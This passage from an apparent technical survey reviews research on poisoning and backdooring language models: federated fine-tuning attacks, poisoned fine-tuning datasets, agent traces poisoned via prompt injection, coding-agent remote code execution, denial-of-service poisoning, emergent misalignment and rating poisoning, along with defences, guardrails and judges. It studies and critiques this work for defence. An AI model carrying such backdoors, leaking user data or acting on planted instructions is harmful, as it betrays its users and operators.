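The malicious clients' own product has a weight of only 4%, but the mixed products have a weight of 32%. No client submitted the mixed products, so even checking each client's own product wouldn't cover them.

### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gradient Assembly Poisoning, an attack on this kind of system. The attacker controls 2 of 10 clients, and all 10 take part in every round. The attacker knows how the system works and can see the shared matrices, but not the other clients' data. The attacker trains a harmful adapter in private, then uses the two clients' updates to steer the shared A and B towards it over many rounds.

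The table compares models trained with and without the attack on a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, and higher is better. Perplexity uses another language model to measure how unnatural the text is, and lower is better.

| Model | Answers with malicious content | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.4% → 6.6% | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 |
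| LLaMA-13B | 0.4% → 3.7% | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 3.1% → 5.1% | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.3% → 5.6% | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0% → 0.7% | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 |

These effects are smaller than they appear from the paper's headline figures. Errors rose from 0.81% to 7.56% of LLaMA-7B's answers on geography and engineering, which the paper reports as an increase of more than 800%. The paper also reports a drop in LLaMA-13B's BLEU score in its text but an increase in its results table. Three standard detectors caught at most 1.2% of the malicious updates, but perplexity rose by more than 50% in four of the five models, so an operator tracking it would have had good reason to investigate.

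Dong and colleagues propose that servers check the product AB as well as A and B separately, with stricter checks on the most sensitive layers. They didn't test either measure. They worry that checking the product would use up some of the computation that LoRA saves, but a simple size check needn't use much. The squared size of AB is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (AᵀA)(BBᵀ). For an adapter of width 8, AᵀA and BBᵀ are both 8 by 8 matrices, so the server doesn't have to compute the full product.

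It's less clear that a size check would stop this attack, because the attacker moves A and B towards the harmful adapter gradually, so the product may also change by an ordinary amount each round. The scalar example shows that checking A and B separately can miss a harmful update, but the experiments don't show how much of the attack's success depends on this. Some of that success may come from the same slow drift that gets past norm clipping.

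### Small amounts of poison on many honest clients

Companies fine-tune language models on public datasets and users' conversations, so an attacker who plants examples there may be able to poison many honest clients at once without controlling any of them.

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, simulated this with 10 honest clients that fine-tuned Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B to answer factual questions. The poisoned examples taught the model to add a malicious link to its answer when a question contained the trigger, an ordinary or nonsense word. The attack success rate is the share of questions with the trigger that got the attacker's output. It was between 93% and 99.5% when 10% of the training data was poisoned and the poison was spread across all the clients.

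Much less poison was enough to have a serious effect:

| Clients with poisoned data | Poison rate on those clients | Share of all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Over 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Over 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 6% | 6% | About 95% |

(The third column assumes all clients have the same amount of data.) Spreading the poison seems to help the attacker, since 2% across all clients had more effect than 4% concentrated on four.

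This is because the honest parts of the clients' updates vary, while the poisoned parts all point in the same direction. Suppose the backdoor contributes 0.1 to each of ten updates. The average also contains 0.1, although no single update looks unusual. A lone malicious client would have to contribute 1.0 to have the same effect, and robust aggregation is designed to detect such outliers. In the first row of the table, poisoning some of one honest client's data had almost no effect. An attacker who fully controlled that client could use model replacement to scale up its update, but this would risk exposing it.

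Zhao, Hu and Liu also measured how the backdoor signal's strength changes during training. It rises quickly, peaks, and then fades as the model learns the backdoor, because examples that already produce the attacker's intended output generate only small gradients. By then, the affected clients' updates look much like those of other clients, so a server that starts checking late may find nothing even though the backdoor is in place.

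Their results are more mixed than their claim that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and FreqFed, which groups updates by their frequency patterns, both held the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. Both failed once most clients did. This weakness is serious if every client trains on the same public dataset, but not if the poisoned data reaches only a few clients.

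### Three defences and what they look for

The defence Safe-FedLLM (Tao and colleagues) checks the updates that clients send. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead has honest clients search their own data for poisoned examples. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of clients whose updates are suspiciously similar.

| | Safe-FedLLM | ProtegoFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
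| Source of the poison | Malicious clients | Data that honest clients collect | Malicious clients |
| Signal | Direction in which B changes in the first layer | Frequency pattern of each example's gradient in the last layer | Unusually close agreement between updates |
| Amount of poison in the main tests | 20% to 50% of clients | 10% of every client's data | Up to 40% of clients |
| Detected | Over 99% of malicious updates (best version) | 92% to 100% of poisoned examples | 95.5% of malicious clients |
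| Attacks in the main tests | Fine-tuning on harmful answers | Four existing backdoor attacks | Five existing backdoor attacks |

**Safe-FedLLM** uses a classifier that developers train in advance on labelled honest and malicious updates. The classifier multiplies each entry in the change to B by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability that the update is malicious. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight in the average.

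The malicious clients in these tests fine-tuned on harmful answers to weaken the model's safety training, and the attack used no trigger. With Llama-3.1-8B and 3 malicious clients out of 10, the share of answers to harmful requests that another language model judged safe fell from 76% to 15%. Multi-Krum raised it only to 21%, while the best version of Safe-FedLLM raised it to 77%.

In that version, each client also trains a second "shadow" adapter, which the server uses only for detection. The shadow always starts from the same point, so the classifier stays accurate even as the shared model changes. This version wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of honest updates, compared with up to 18% in the versions without a shadow. But a malicious client trains its own shadow, so the server has to trust that it used the same data for both adapters. Tao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about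 the defence, and such an attacker seems likely to exploit that trust.

The classifier also works for only one base model, and every client has to start from the random adapter used to train the classifier. It examines B without A, so it has the same weakness that Dong and colleagues describe. Nobody appears to have tested it against their attack.

**ProtegoFed** runs once before training. Each client calculates a gradient for every example, converts it to the frequency domain and groups examples with similar results. Poisoned examples tend to form their own group because they all train the model to give the same response. The client sends the server the centre of its largest group, and the server combines similar centres into a global centre. Each client then regroups its examples and keeps only those in the same group as the global centre.

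This last step matters because a client may have more poisoned examples than clean ones, so keeping its largest group would keep the poison. In a test where poison dominated the data on 60% of clients, split between two unrelated attacks, local grouping found only 11% of the poisoned examples, but adding the global centre raised this to 99%. The method failed when the same kind of poison dominated on every client, though such a high poison rate would probably be noticed.

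In the main tests, with 25 clients, Zhao and colleagues cut the attack success rate to zero for all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Without a defence, the rate ranged from 21% to nearly 100%. Krum left it above 90% in most cases, which fits the earlier finding that Krum fails when most clients have poisoned data. On completely clean data, filtering lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the whole procedure took about 13 seconds.

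These are the most impressive results of the three, but the defence relies on clients to remove their own poisoned data, and a malicious client can skip the filtering. ProtegoFed would therefore have to work alongside a defence against malicious clients, as Zhao and colleagues suggest.

**FedGraph** takes almost the opposite approach to Krum, treating close agreement between updates as a warning sign. Honest clients have different data, so their updates should vary more. FedGraph links every pair of clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, describes each client's position in the resulting network, and excludes clients whose positions don't fit with the majority.

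For attacks that made LLaMA2-7B-Chat respond negatively to a trigger, FedGraph detected 95.5% of malicious clients and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. FreqFed detected 23% of malicious clients and wrongly excluded 52% of honest ones. The attack success rate was between 44% and 92% under plain averaging, and FedGraph reduced it to zero.

However, the paper's claim that success rates consistently fall below 10% is wrong. For attacks that made models mislabel the sentiment of a text, the rates remained between 29% and 50%. This may not mean that the backdoor survived, because the models gave the attacker's label about as often without the trigger, and the task has only two labels. But some other attacks also exceeded 10%, including one that still got LLaMA to answer harmful requests 21% of the time.

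The models had a perplexity of about 256,000 with plain averaging and 353 with FedGraph, and a BLEU score of about 0.01 with either method. FedGraph clearly helped, but these scores suggest that the models were barely usable even with the defence, so it's hard to tell how well FedGraph would protect a good model.

The main tests of ProtegoFed and FedGraph used existing attacks that were not designed to evade these defences. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the defences would detect an attacker who knows which signal to hide. FedGraph may also struggle with a lone malicious client, because there is no other malicious client for it to agree with.

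### When the server is malicious

All three defences assume an honest server. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai et al., 2026) studies a server that follows the federated protocol until the final round, then adds a backdoor before sending out the finished model. In one example, the backdoor makes a medical chatbot recommend a particular clinic whenever a patient asks for one.

The server has no client data, so Zhu and colleagues first tried fine-tuning the finished model on other medical questions. They had another language model score the model's ordinary answers from 0 to 10. The attack success rate is the share of answers to trigger questions that contained the advertisement.

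| Data used to add the backdoor | Attack success rate | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 7.69 |
| Questions and answers written by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

Only the clients' own data gave both a reliable backdoor and good ordinary answers. The server can approximate this data because the clients' updates reveal many of the words in it. Another language model turns these words into realistic questions and answers, which the server uses to add the backdoor. This worked almost as well as using the real data, with success rates of 95% to 100% for a fully fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B. The server often needed to analyse only 5% of the clients' updates.

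Success rates for the same model were between 88% and 100% with LoRA adapters of width 1,024. At width 512 they fell to between 72% and 75%, although they stayed above 90% for another model, Qwen3-8B. Both widths are far larger than usual. The other studies here that give a width used 4 to 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of width 1,024 has half as many parameters as the matrix. Zhu and colleagues found narrow adapters hard to train in their setup, so their main results don't show how well the attack would work on adapters of typical width.

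With secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined update, the attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time. Adding noise to the updates left the success rate at 95% or more and roughly halved the quality of ordinary answers. Clients could notice that the final change to the model was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as the average earlier one, but the server could make a smaller change to avoid this check.

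The most promising measure was for clients to fine-tune the finished model on their own clean data. Each step in this test used five questions and answers:

| Extra training steps | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 95% | 87% | 85% | 80% | 42% | 15% | 8% |

Zhu and colleagues think the backdoor fades because its trigger is an ordinary request rather than a rare word, so clean training data affects the same behaviour. The test used a fully fine-tuned model rather than one with an adapter, and the attacker hadn't tried to make the backdoor last. Lyu and colleagues' attack on personalised image classifiers shows that a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning if the attacker plans for it. If a client stopped fine-tuning after 20 steps, the backdoor would still work 80% of the time, and the client couldn't detect this without knowing the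 trigger.

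## Poisoned fine-tuning datasets for language models and agents

Most organisations that fine-tune a language model do it without federated learning. One team collects examples from its own records, contractors, public repositories or another model's output, and trains on them together. An attacker who gets examples into that dataset can't scale up an update the way a malicious client in federated learning can. But no updates from honest clients dilute the poison, and nobody checks the update for outliers before merging it.

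### What a few examples can teach

In *supervised fine-tuning*, each example is a prompt paired with the answer the model should give. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Training makes the tokens of the supplied answer more probable by reducing this error:

error = −Σ log p(next token, given the prompt and the answer so far)

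The error depends only on the probability the model assigns to the supplied answer, so the model learns harmful answers in the same way as helpful ones.

The spam filter's formula can show why a few examples are enough. Suppose a model's score for complying with harmful requests is −5, which gives a probability of 0.7%. The trigger adds a weight, initially zero, to this score. Each poisoned example pairs a harmful request containing the trigger with a compliant answer. With a step size of 0.3, the probability of complying when the trigger is present rises to 11% after 10 examples, 51% after 20 and 90% after 53. Without the trigger, it stays at 0.7%.

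As with the nonsense word in the spam filter, examples without the trigger leave its weight unchanged, so 100,000 requests for recipes interfere no more than 1,000 do. Refusals of harmful requests don't contradict the rule unless they contain the trigger. But the poisoned examples have to be consistent. If half of the examples with the trigger ended in a refusal, the probability of a refusal would settle around 50%.

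In a real language model, the weights that respond to the trigger also serve other purposes, so ordinary training disturbs the backdoor somewhat, by an amount that has to be measured experimentally.

### Count or share?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, is best known for its result on models trained from scratch. Training on 250 poisoned documents was enough to make models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poison was only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

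The fine-tuning experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned examples taught the model to answer harmful questions when they were followed by a trigger of three Latin-looking words. For each poisoned example, the dataset also contained a harmful question without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The remaining examples were ordinary instructions. The attack success rate was the share of triggered harmful test questions that the model answered, as judged by GPT-4o.

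The amount of ordinary data made very little difference. Souly and colleagues fitted this formula to the results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Solving it for β gives the approximate number of poisoned examples an attacker needs:

| Size of dataset | Poison for 50% success | Poison for 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 (1.7%) | 30 (3.0%) |
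| 10,000 | 19 (0.19%) | 32 (0.32%) |
| 100,000 | 20 (0.02%) | 34 (0.034%) |

The poison count is "near-constant" because the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples when the dataset is 100 times larger, so the poison rate falls by a factor of nearly 100. The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern, because Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

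GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern, but it needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it reliably answered harmful questions. In a second test, the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) supports this with a different kind of poison, in which the answer to a harmful request is only the word "Sure". As the number of poisoned examples rose from 20 to 50, the share of triggered requests answered with "Sure" rose to nearly 100%. The trend was similar for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

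An operator therefore can't dilute this kind of poison by adding unrelated data. A rule that accepts a dataset if at least 99.9% of it comes from trusted sources would allow 100 untrusted examples in a dataset of 100,000, about three times as many as the formula gives for 80% success.

### When the count stops being constant

The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only if the rest of the training procedure does too. For GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a sixteenth of its highest setting. Larger batches could also dilute the poison, as they would in the spam filter. Souly and colleagues used the same batch size for every dataset in each fine-tuning experiment, so they didn't test what happens when an operator uses larger batches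 for larger datasets.

The order of the examples also matters, and the attack worked best when poisoned and ordinary examples were mixed randomly. When all the poisoned examples came first, the ordinary ones that followed weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them the success rate was close to zero. Putting at least 100 poisoned examples at the end worked well, but much less so if the learning rate fell steadily during training, as it does in many real training runs. For reasons not yet well explained, twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the start of training but not at the end, as if the ordinary training in between had made the model harder to poison.

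Training that targets the unwanted behaviour removes it much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo models that had the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples, none containing the trigger, cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But the defender must know what the backdoor does to write such examples, and an operator who suspects nothing has no reason to write them.

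The number of refusals in each dataset always matched the number of poisoned examples, so a dataset of 100,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, contained just 100 refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model for safety would include many more. The experiments show that adding *unrelated* data barely weakens the attack, but they don't show how many poisoned examples an attack needs when the dataset contains thousands of refusals of similar requests.

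The behaviours were also simple: gibberish, a change of language, or compliance with a request. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, and whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examined both questions together by poisoning the pretraining of models that were then made into agents with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A poison rate of 0.1% was enough to backdoor a model with 4 billion parameters. At 0.01% and below, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage of training. These low-rate results come from single training runs, but they are a good reason not to assume that 250 documents are always enough.

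### Why ordinary tests miss the poison

Souly and colleagues compared the original Llama with two fine-tuned versions on standard multiple-choice tests. One version was fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and the other on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned. The poisoned model answered 96% of harmful questions when the trigger was present and none when it was absent.

| Test | Original | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
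|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Hard science questions | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Fine-tuning lowered both models' scores, partly because it trained them to write free-form answers, so they often failed to give the letter of the right option. But the poisoned model did better than the clean one on every test, so an operator who picked the higher-scoring model would have deployed the one with the backdoor. This doesn't mean that poison improves models in general, because each test had only 100 questions, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model did better because its dataset was more varied.

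*PoisonForge* (2026) reports similar results from a larger comparison. The attacker wants the model to mention a chosen name, such as a brand, whenever it does a particular kind of task. With 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the scores of 12 models on three standard tests differed from those of the original models by an average of 1.0 percentage point, and never by more than 3.4. A clean holdout would reveal the attack only if it included the attacker's chosen task and somebody noticed the name in the answers.

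### Agents that learn from recorded work

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for example by clicking links, looking up orders or running commands. Developers fine-tune agents on *traces*, which record what the agent saw at each step (the prompt) and what it did next (the answer). Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers often have a powerful "teacher" model carry out tasks and fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on the teacher's traces.

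Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three ways to poison this process in *Malice in Agentland*. The attacker can insert poisoned traces directly into the dataset, publish a base model that already has a backdoor, or alter the websites and tools that the teacher uses. In each case, the attacker wants the student to send private information to an outside server. The attacker knows which actions the agent can take and how to write them, but doesn't need access to the agent's parameters.

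They used two benchmarks, τ-Bench and WebArena. In τ-Bench, the agent handles customer service, using tools to look up and change orders. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites that imitate real ones. The *task success rate* is the share of tasks the agent completes, and the *attack success rate* is the share in which it sends data to the attacker's address.

#### Poisoned traces

For τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues started with 4,000 clean examples from an online shop. They hid the trigger in a tool's reply and followed it with an action that leaked the customer's details. For WebArena, they started with 45,000 examples and put the trigger in a part of the page that human visitors can't see.

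| Benchmark | Poison count | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| τ-Bench | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Above zero |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The jump between 80 and 100 examples is very steep. It would take several training runs at each count to know whether the threshold lies there or one run happened to learn the backdoor and another didn't.

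Boisvert and colleagues present these results as extending Souly and colleagues' finding to agents. The results show that a small number of poisoned traces can be enough, but not whether the number or the rate of poisoned traces matters, because the amount of clean data was fixed within each benchmark. Attacks on the larger WebArena dataset needed more poisoned examples but a lower rate, and the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to tell why.

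With 200 poisoned examples in τ-Bench, the attack success rate was higher for larger models, at 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Not every attack follows this pattern. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise steadily with size. In earlier work on larger models, one kind of backdoor had spread almost perfectly between languages, but it didn't spread at all in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Results from large models may therefore not predict how well attacks work on the small models that run on devices.

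The choice of trigger also made a big difference. At a poison rate of 5% in WebArena, a trigger of about 100 tokens of natural-looking text worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Raising the rate to 25% brought the random string to 59.0%, but the agent's task success rate fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. Screening data for strange strings is therefore likely to miss the most effective triggers, which look like ordinary text.

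The backdoor also carried over to a job that the poisoned data didn't cover. Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on poisoned traces from a shop, then tested them on airline tasks. At a 5% poison rate, the 7-billion-parameter agent leaked data in 82% of tasks when the trigger was present, but the 3-billion-parameter agent did so in only 1%.

Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 23% of the shop tasks. Clean fine-tuning raised this to 42%, and poisoned fine-tuning raised it to between 35% and 39%. The paper describes the poisoned agents as matching the clean ones, which slightly overstates their performance. But an operator with only the poisoned dataset would have no clean agent for comparison and would probably be pleased with the large improvement.

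#### Poisoned websites and tools

The most original of the three attacks doesn't require access to the dataset. The attacker uses *prompt injection*, placing instructions for the teacher model in a web page or a tool's reply. If the teacher follows them, the harmful action appears in its trace as a normal part of the job, and the developer fine-tunes the student on that trace.

In the web experiment, the poisoned traces also had to pass the developer's quality control. One model wrote a goal to fit each recorded trace, and another kept only the traces that made sense for their goals. After this filtering, 1,242 of the 54,000 examples (2.3%) were poisoned. In the τ-Bench experiment, a compromised tool produced 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000.

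When the same injected instructions appeared in later tasks, the fine-tuned students followed them 91.65% of the time in WebArena and 100% of the time in τ-Bench. Prompt injection also works on many agents that nobody has poisoned, so Boisvert and colleagues gave the same instructions to the students before fine-tuning. Those students followed them 41% of the time in WebArena and 17% in τ-Bench, which shows that training on the poisoned traces made the attack much more reliable.

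It would have been better to compare these students with ones fine-tuned on clean traces. Before fine-tuning, the web student completed only 0.6% of its tasks, so it may sometimes have failed to follow the injected instructions because it was bad at using tools. Clean fine-tuning might have made it better at following them too. Part of the increase could therefore come from greater competence, although the jump to 100% in τ-Bench is too large for this to be the most likely explanation.

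The trigger here is also the full set of injected instructions. Boisvert and colleagues didn't test whether the student models became more likely to follow *other* injected instructions, which would be a much more serious problem.

#### A backdoored base model

For the remaining attack, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned agents on clean data, with initial poison rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in τ-Bench after up to 5,000 clean examples, and at 100% in WebArena, where the clean data came from the same source as the original dataset.

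This seems to conflict with the work of Souly and colleagues, who removed a backdoor almost completely with clean data, but the settings were very different. They used up to 100,000 clean examples, and their backdoors came from far fewer poisoned ones. In the τ-Bench test, the clean training also used a learning rate of one millionth, a tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor, and ran for two passes instead of five. Only 70 of the clean examples came from the airline tasks used for testing, and the rest were general tool-use examples. The result shows that a short round of fine-tuning at a low learning rate doesn't clean a heavily poisoned model. This is still worrying because many people adapt downloaded models this way.

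### How the agents' defences performed

Boisvert and colleagues ran both kinds of poisoned dataset through four *guardrail models*, language models trained to flag harmful content. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples flagged, then the share of clean examples flagged by mistake.

| Guardrail model | Poisoned traces, WebArena | Poisoned traces, τ-Bench | Poisoned environment, WebArena | Poisoned environment, τ-Bench |
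|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1%, 0.1% | 0%, 0.9% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2%, 0.6% | 4.3%, 6.3% | 69.3%, 0% | 9.7%, 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0%, 0.8% | 0%, 0.2% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5%, 9.3% | 7.8%, 51.8% | 6.6%, 6.0% | 20.8%, 50.3% |

Nearly all of these results are useless. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop data because it contained addresses and card numbers, which customer service data always contains. Sending data to a web address isn't harmful in itself, so a model that looks at a single step has little evidence of an attack.

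The exception is AprielGuard, which caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues play this down because hundreds of poisoned examples would remain, about 380 of the 1,242 by their percentage. In their own experiments with poisoned traces, 225 examples was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 worked almost every time. The filter may therefore have been more useful than they suggest, but they didn't test this by retraining a student on the filtered data. The filter also relied on the poison containing blatant instructions, and an attacker could try to write subtler ones.

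Another defence, Watch the Weights, looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's parameters. It caught every attack on the backdoored base models, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks, so it was about as useful as flagging every task. These false alarms occurred because its baseline for normal activity came from somewhat different data, and most operators would have the same problem.

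In another test, general-purpose models judged the agent's actions while it worked. In WebArena, GPT-5 mini caught every attack without a false alarm and GPT-5 nano caught 89%, but the full GPT-5 caught only 29%. In τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught no attacks and wrongly flagged 89% of harmless actions, while GPT-5 nano caught 87.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 59% of harmless actions.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to context, since an action can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. A simpler possible explanation is that the judges had different instructions. The attack in both benchmarks was stealing data, but only the WebArena judges were told to look for attempts to do this. Someone should repeat the τ-Bench test with the fuller instructions before concluding that judges can't protect customer service agents.

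An operator could also limit what the agent can do. All of these attacks needed the agent to send data to an address the attacker chose, so letting it contact only approved addresses would block them, whatever the agent has learned. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could then choose another harmful action, such as deleting data or changing permissions, so restricting addresses reduces the damage but doesn't remove the backdoor.

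### Coding agents

Coding agents are an especially attractive target because they are built to run commands. *Trained to betray* (2026), by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make such agents carry out *remote code execution*, in which an attacker's commands run on somebody else's computer. The attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in that computer's software, since the developer has already given the agent permission to run programs. A poisoned customer service agent can leak the records its tools can reach, but a coding agent with a developer's full permissions could reach source code, passwords and the systems that publish software to customers.

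Developers often train coding agents with reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, rewarding them when their code works. Boisvert and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but they doubt that this extra stage would remove a backdoor, because an agent that leaks data and still completes the task gets the full reward. *Kerkoporta* (2026) applies the attack to this two-stage training, using models of 4 and 9 billion parameters inside widely used coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. It measures stealth by comparing the poisoned agents with clean ones on ordinary programming tasks, a comparison that an operator with a single dataset can't make.

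### Answers that never end

A language model ends its answer by producing a special token, and fine-tuning teaches it when to do so. An attacker can interfere with this training to waste computing time. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang et al., 2024) reports that a model asked to repeat something forever still usually stops at about the length of the longest answers in its fine-tuning data. One poisoned example with a very long answer was enough to remove this limit. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it raised output length from about 500 tokens to the maximum of 16,000, and the poisoning cost less than a dollar.

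That makes each such answer 32 times as long. The poisoned model still answers other requests normally, so the attacker has to keep sending requests that trigger the long answers until they slow the service for everyone else or run up a large bill. A hard limit on the length of each answer and a limit on how much each user can request would together contain most of the damage, even if the poison stayed in the model.

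Later work studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *BadThink* (2025) describes a backdoor that lengthens this reasoning, by a factor of more than 17 on one set of maths problems, while leaving the model's answers largely intact. This backdoor is harder to catch with a length limit because hard problems also need long reasoning.

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor is an integrity attack by the definitions used here, since the model works normally until the trigger appears. It is often called a denial-of-service attack too, and it could deny service to a particular victim, for example if an attacker put the trigger in a document that the victim's system has to summarise.

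Attackers have little reason to ruin a fine-tuned language model for every input, because the operator would notice at the first test and go back to the previous checkpoint. An operator who never tests the updated model or has no saved checkpoint lacks this protection.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Poisoned data can also change a model in ways the attacker didn't plan. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious or alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do with unlimited power. It did this about 20% of the time on a set of eight such questions, while the original model almost never did. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the rate reached 50% for some models.

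The broad change seems to depend more on what the examples implied than on the code itself. When the user in each example asked for insecure code for a security class, the same answers caused almost no broad change. One plausible explanation is that training on the original examples made the model more like a character who would deceive a user, because that one change accounts for all 6,000 answers. Such a character also behaves badly in other situations.

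Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, found similar effects after fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and in a larger model when they trained only one rank-1 LoRA adapter.

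Inducing emergent misalignment is a less efficient poisoning attack than a backdoor. The datasets in these experiments consisted entirely of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) mixed good and bad examples and found that between 25% and 75% of the data had to be bad for misalignment to emerge, depending on the subject. The share of bad data matters here because good answers to similar questions directly contradict the bad ones, so diluting the bad data with good examples works. They also found that a few hundred good examples could largely restore a misaligned model.

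An attacker can combine the two methods, though. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when a trigger was present and secure code otherwise. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present, but behaved normally without it.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody has poisoned the data. Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless examples can do this to models already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A drop in refusals after an update therefore doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. To check for poisoning, an operator could fine-tune the same starting checkpoint on a trusted dataset of the same kind and size and see whether refusals drop by a similar amount.

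## Language models retrained on user ratings

To poison a fine-tuning dataset, an attacker usually has to write the answers that the model learns from. Chatbot users don't write the answers, but they can often rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some developers train the next version on those ratings. Each rating is only a single bit, and each person's ratings are mixed with everyone else's, but in experiments a few hundred dishonest ratings were enough to change a small model's behaviour.

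### How a rating changes the model

A logged rating consists of a prompt, the model's answer and the user's verdict. Many developers use these records to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Others train the language model directly on the ratings.

One direct method is KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, used it for most of their attacks. Training lowers this loss, averaged over all ratings:

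loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

- *f* is the rating, 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- *r* is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed and positive if the answer has become more likely.
- *z* is the average of *r* over the answers that the updated model would give to the same prompt. An upvoted answer has to gain more than this average to count as an improvement.
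- β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change. Hilel and colleagues set it to 0.1.
- σ is the formula that turned the spam filter's score into a probability.

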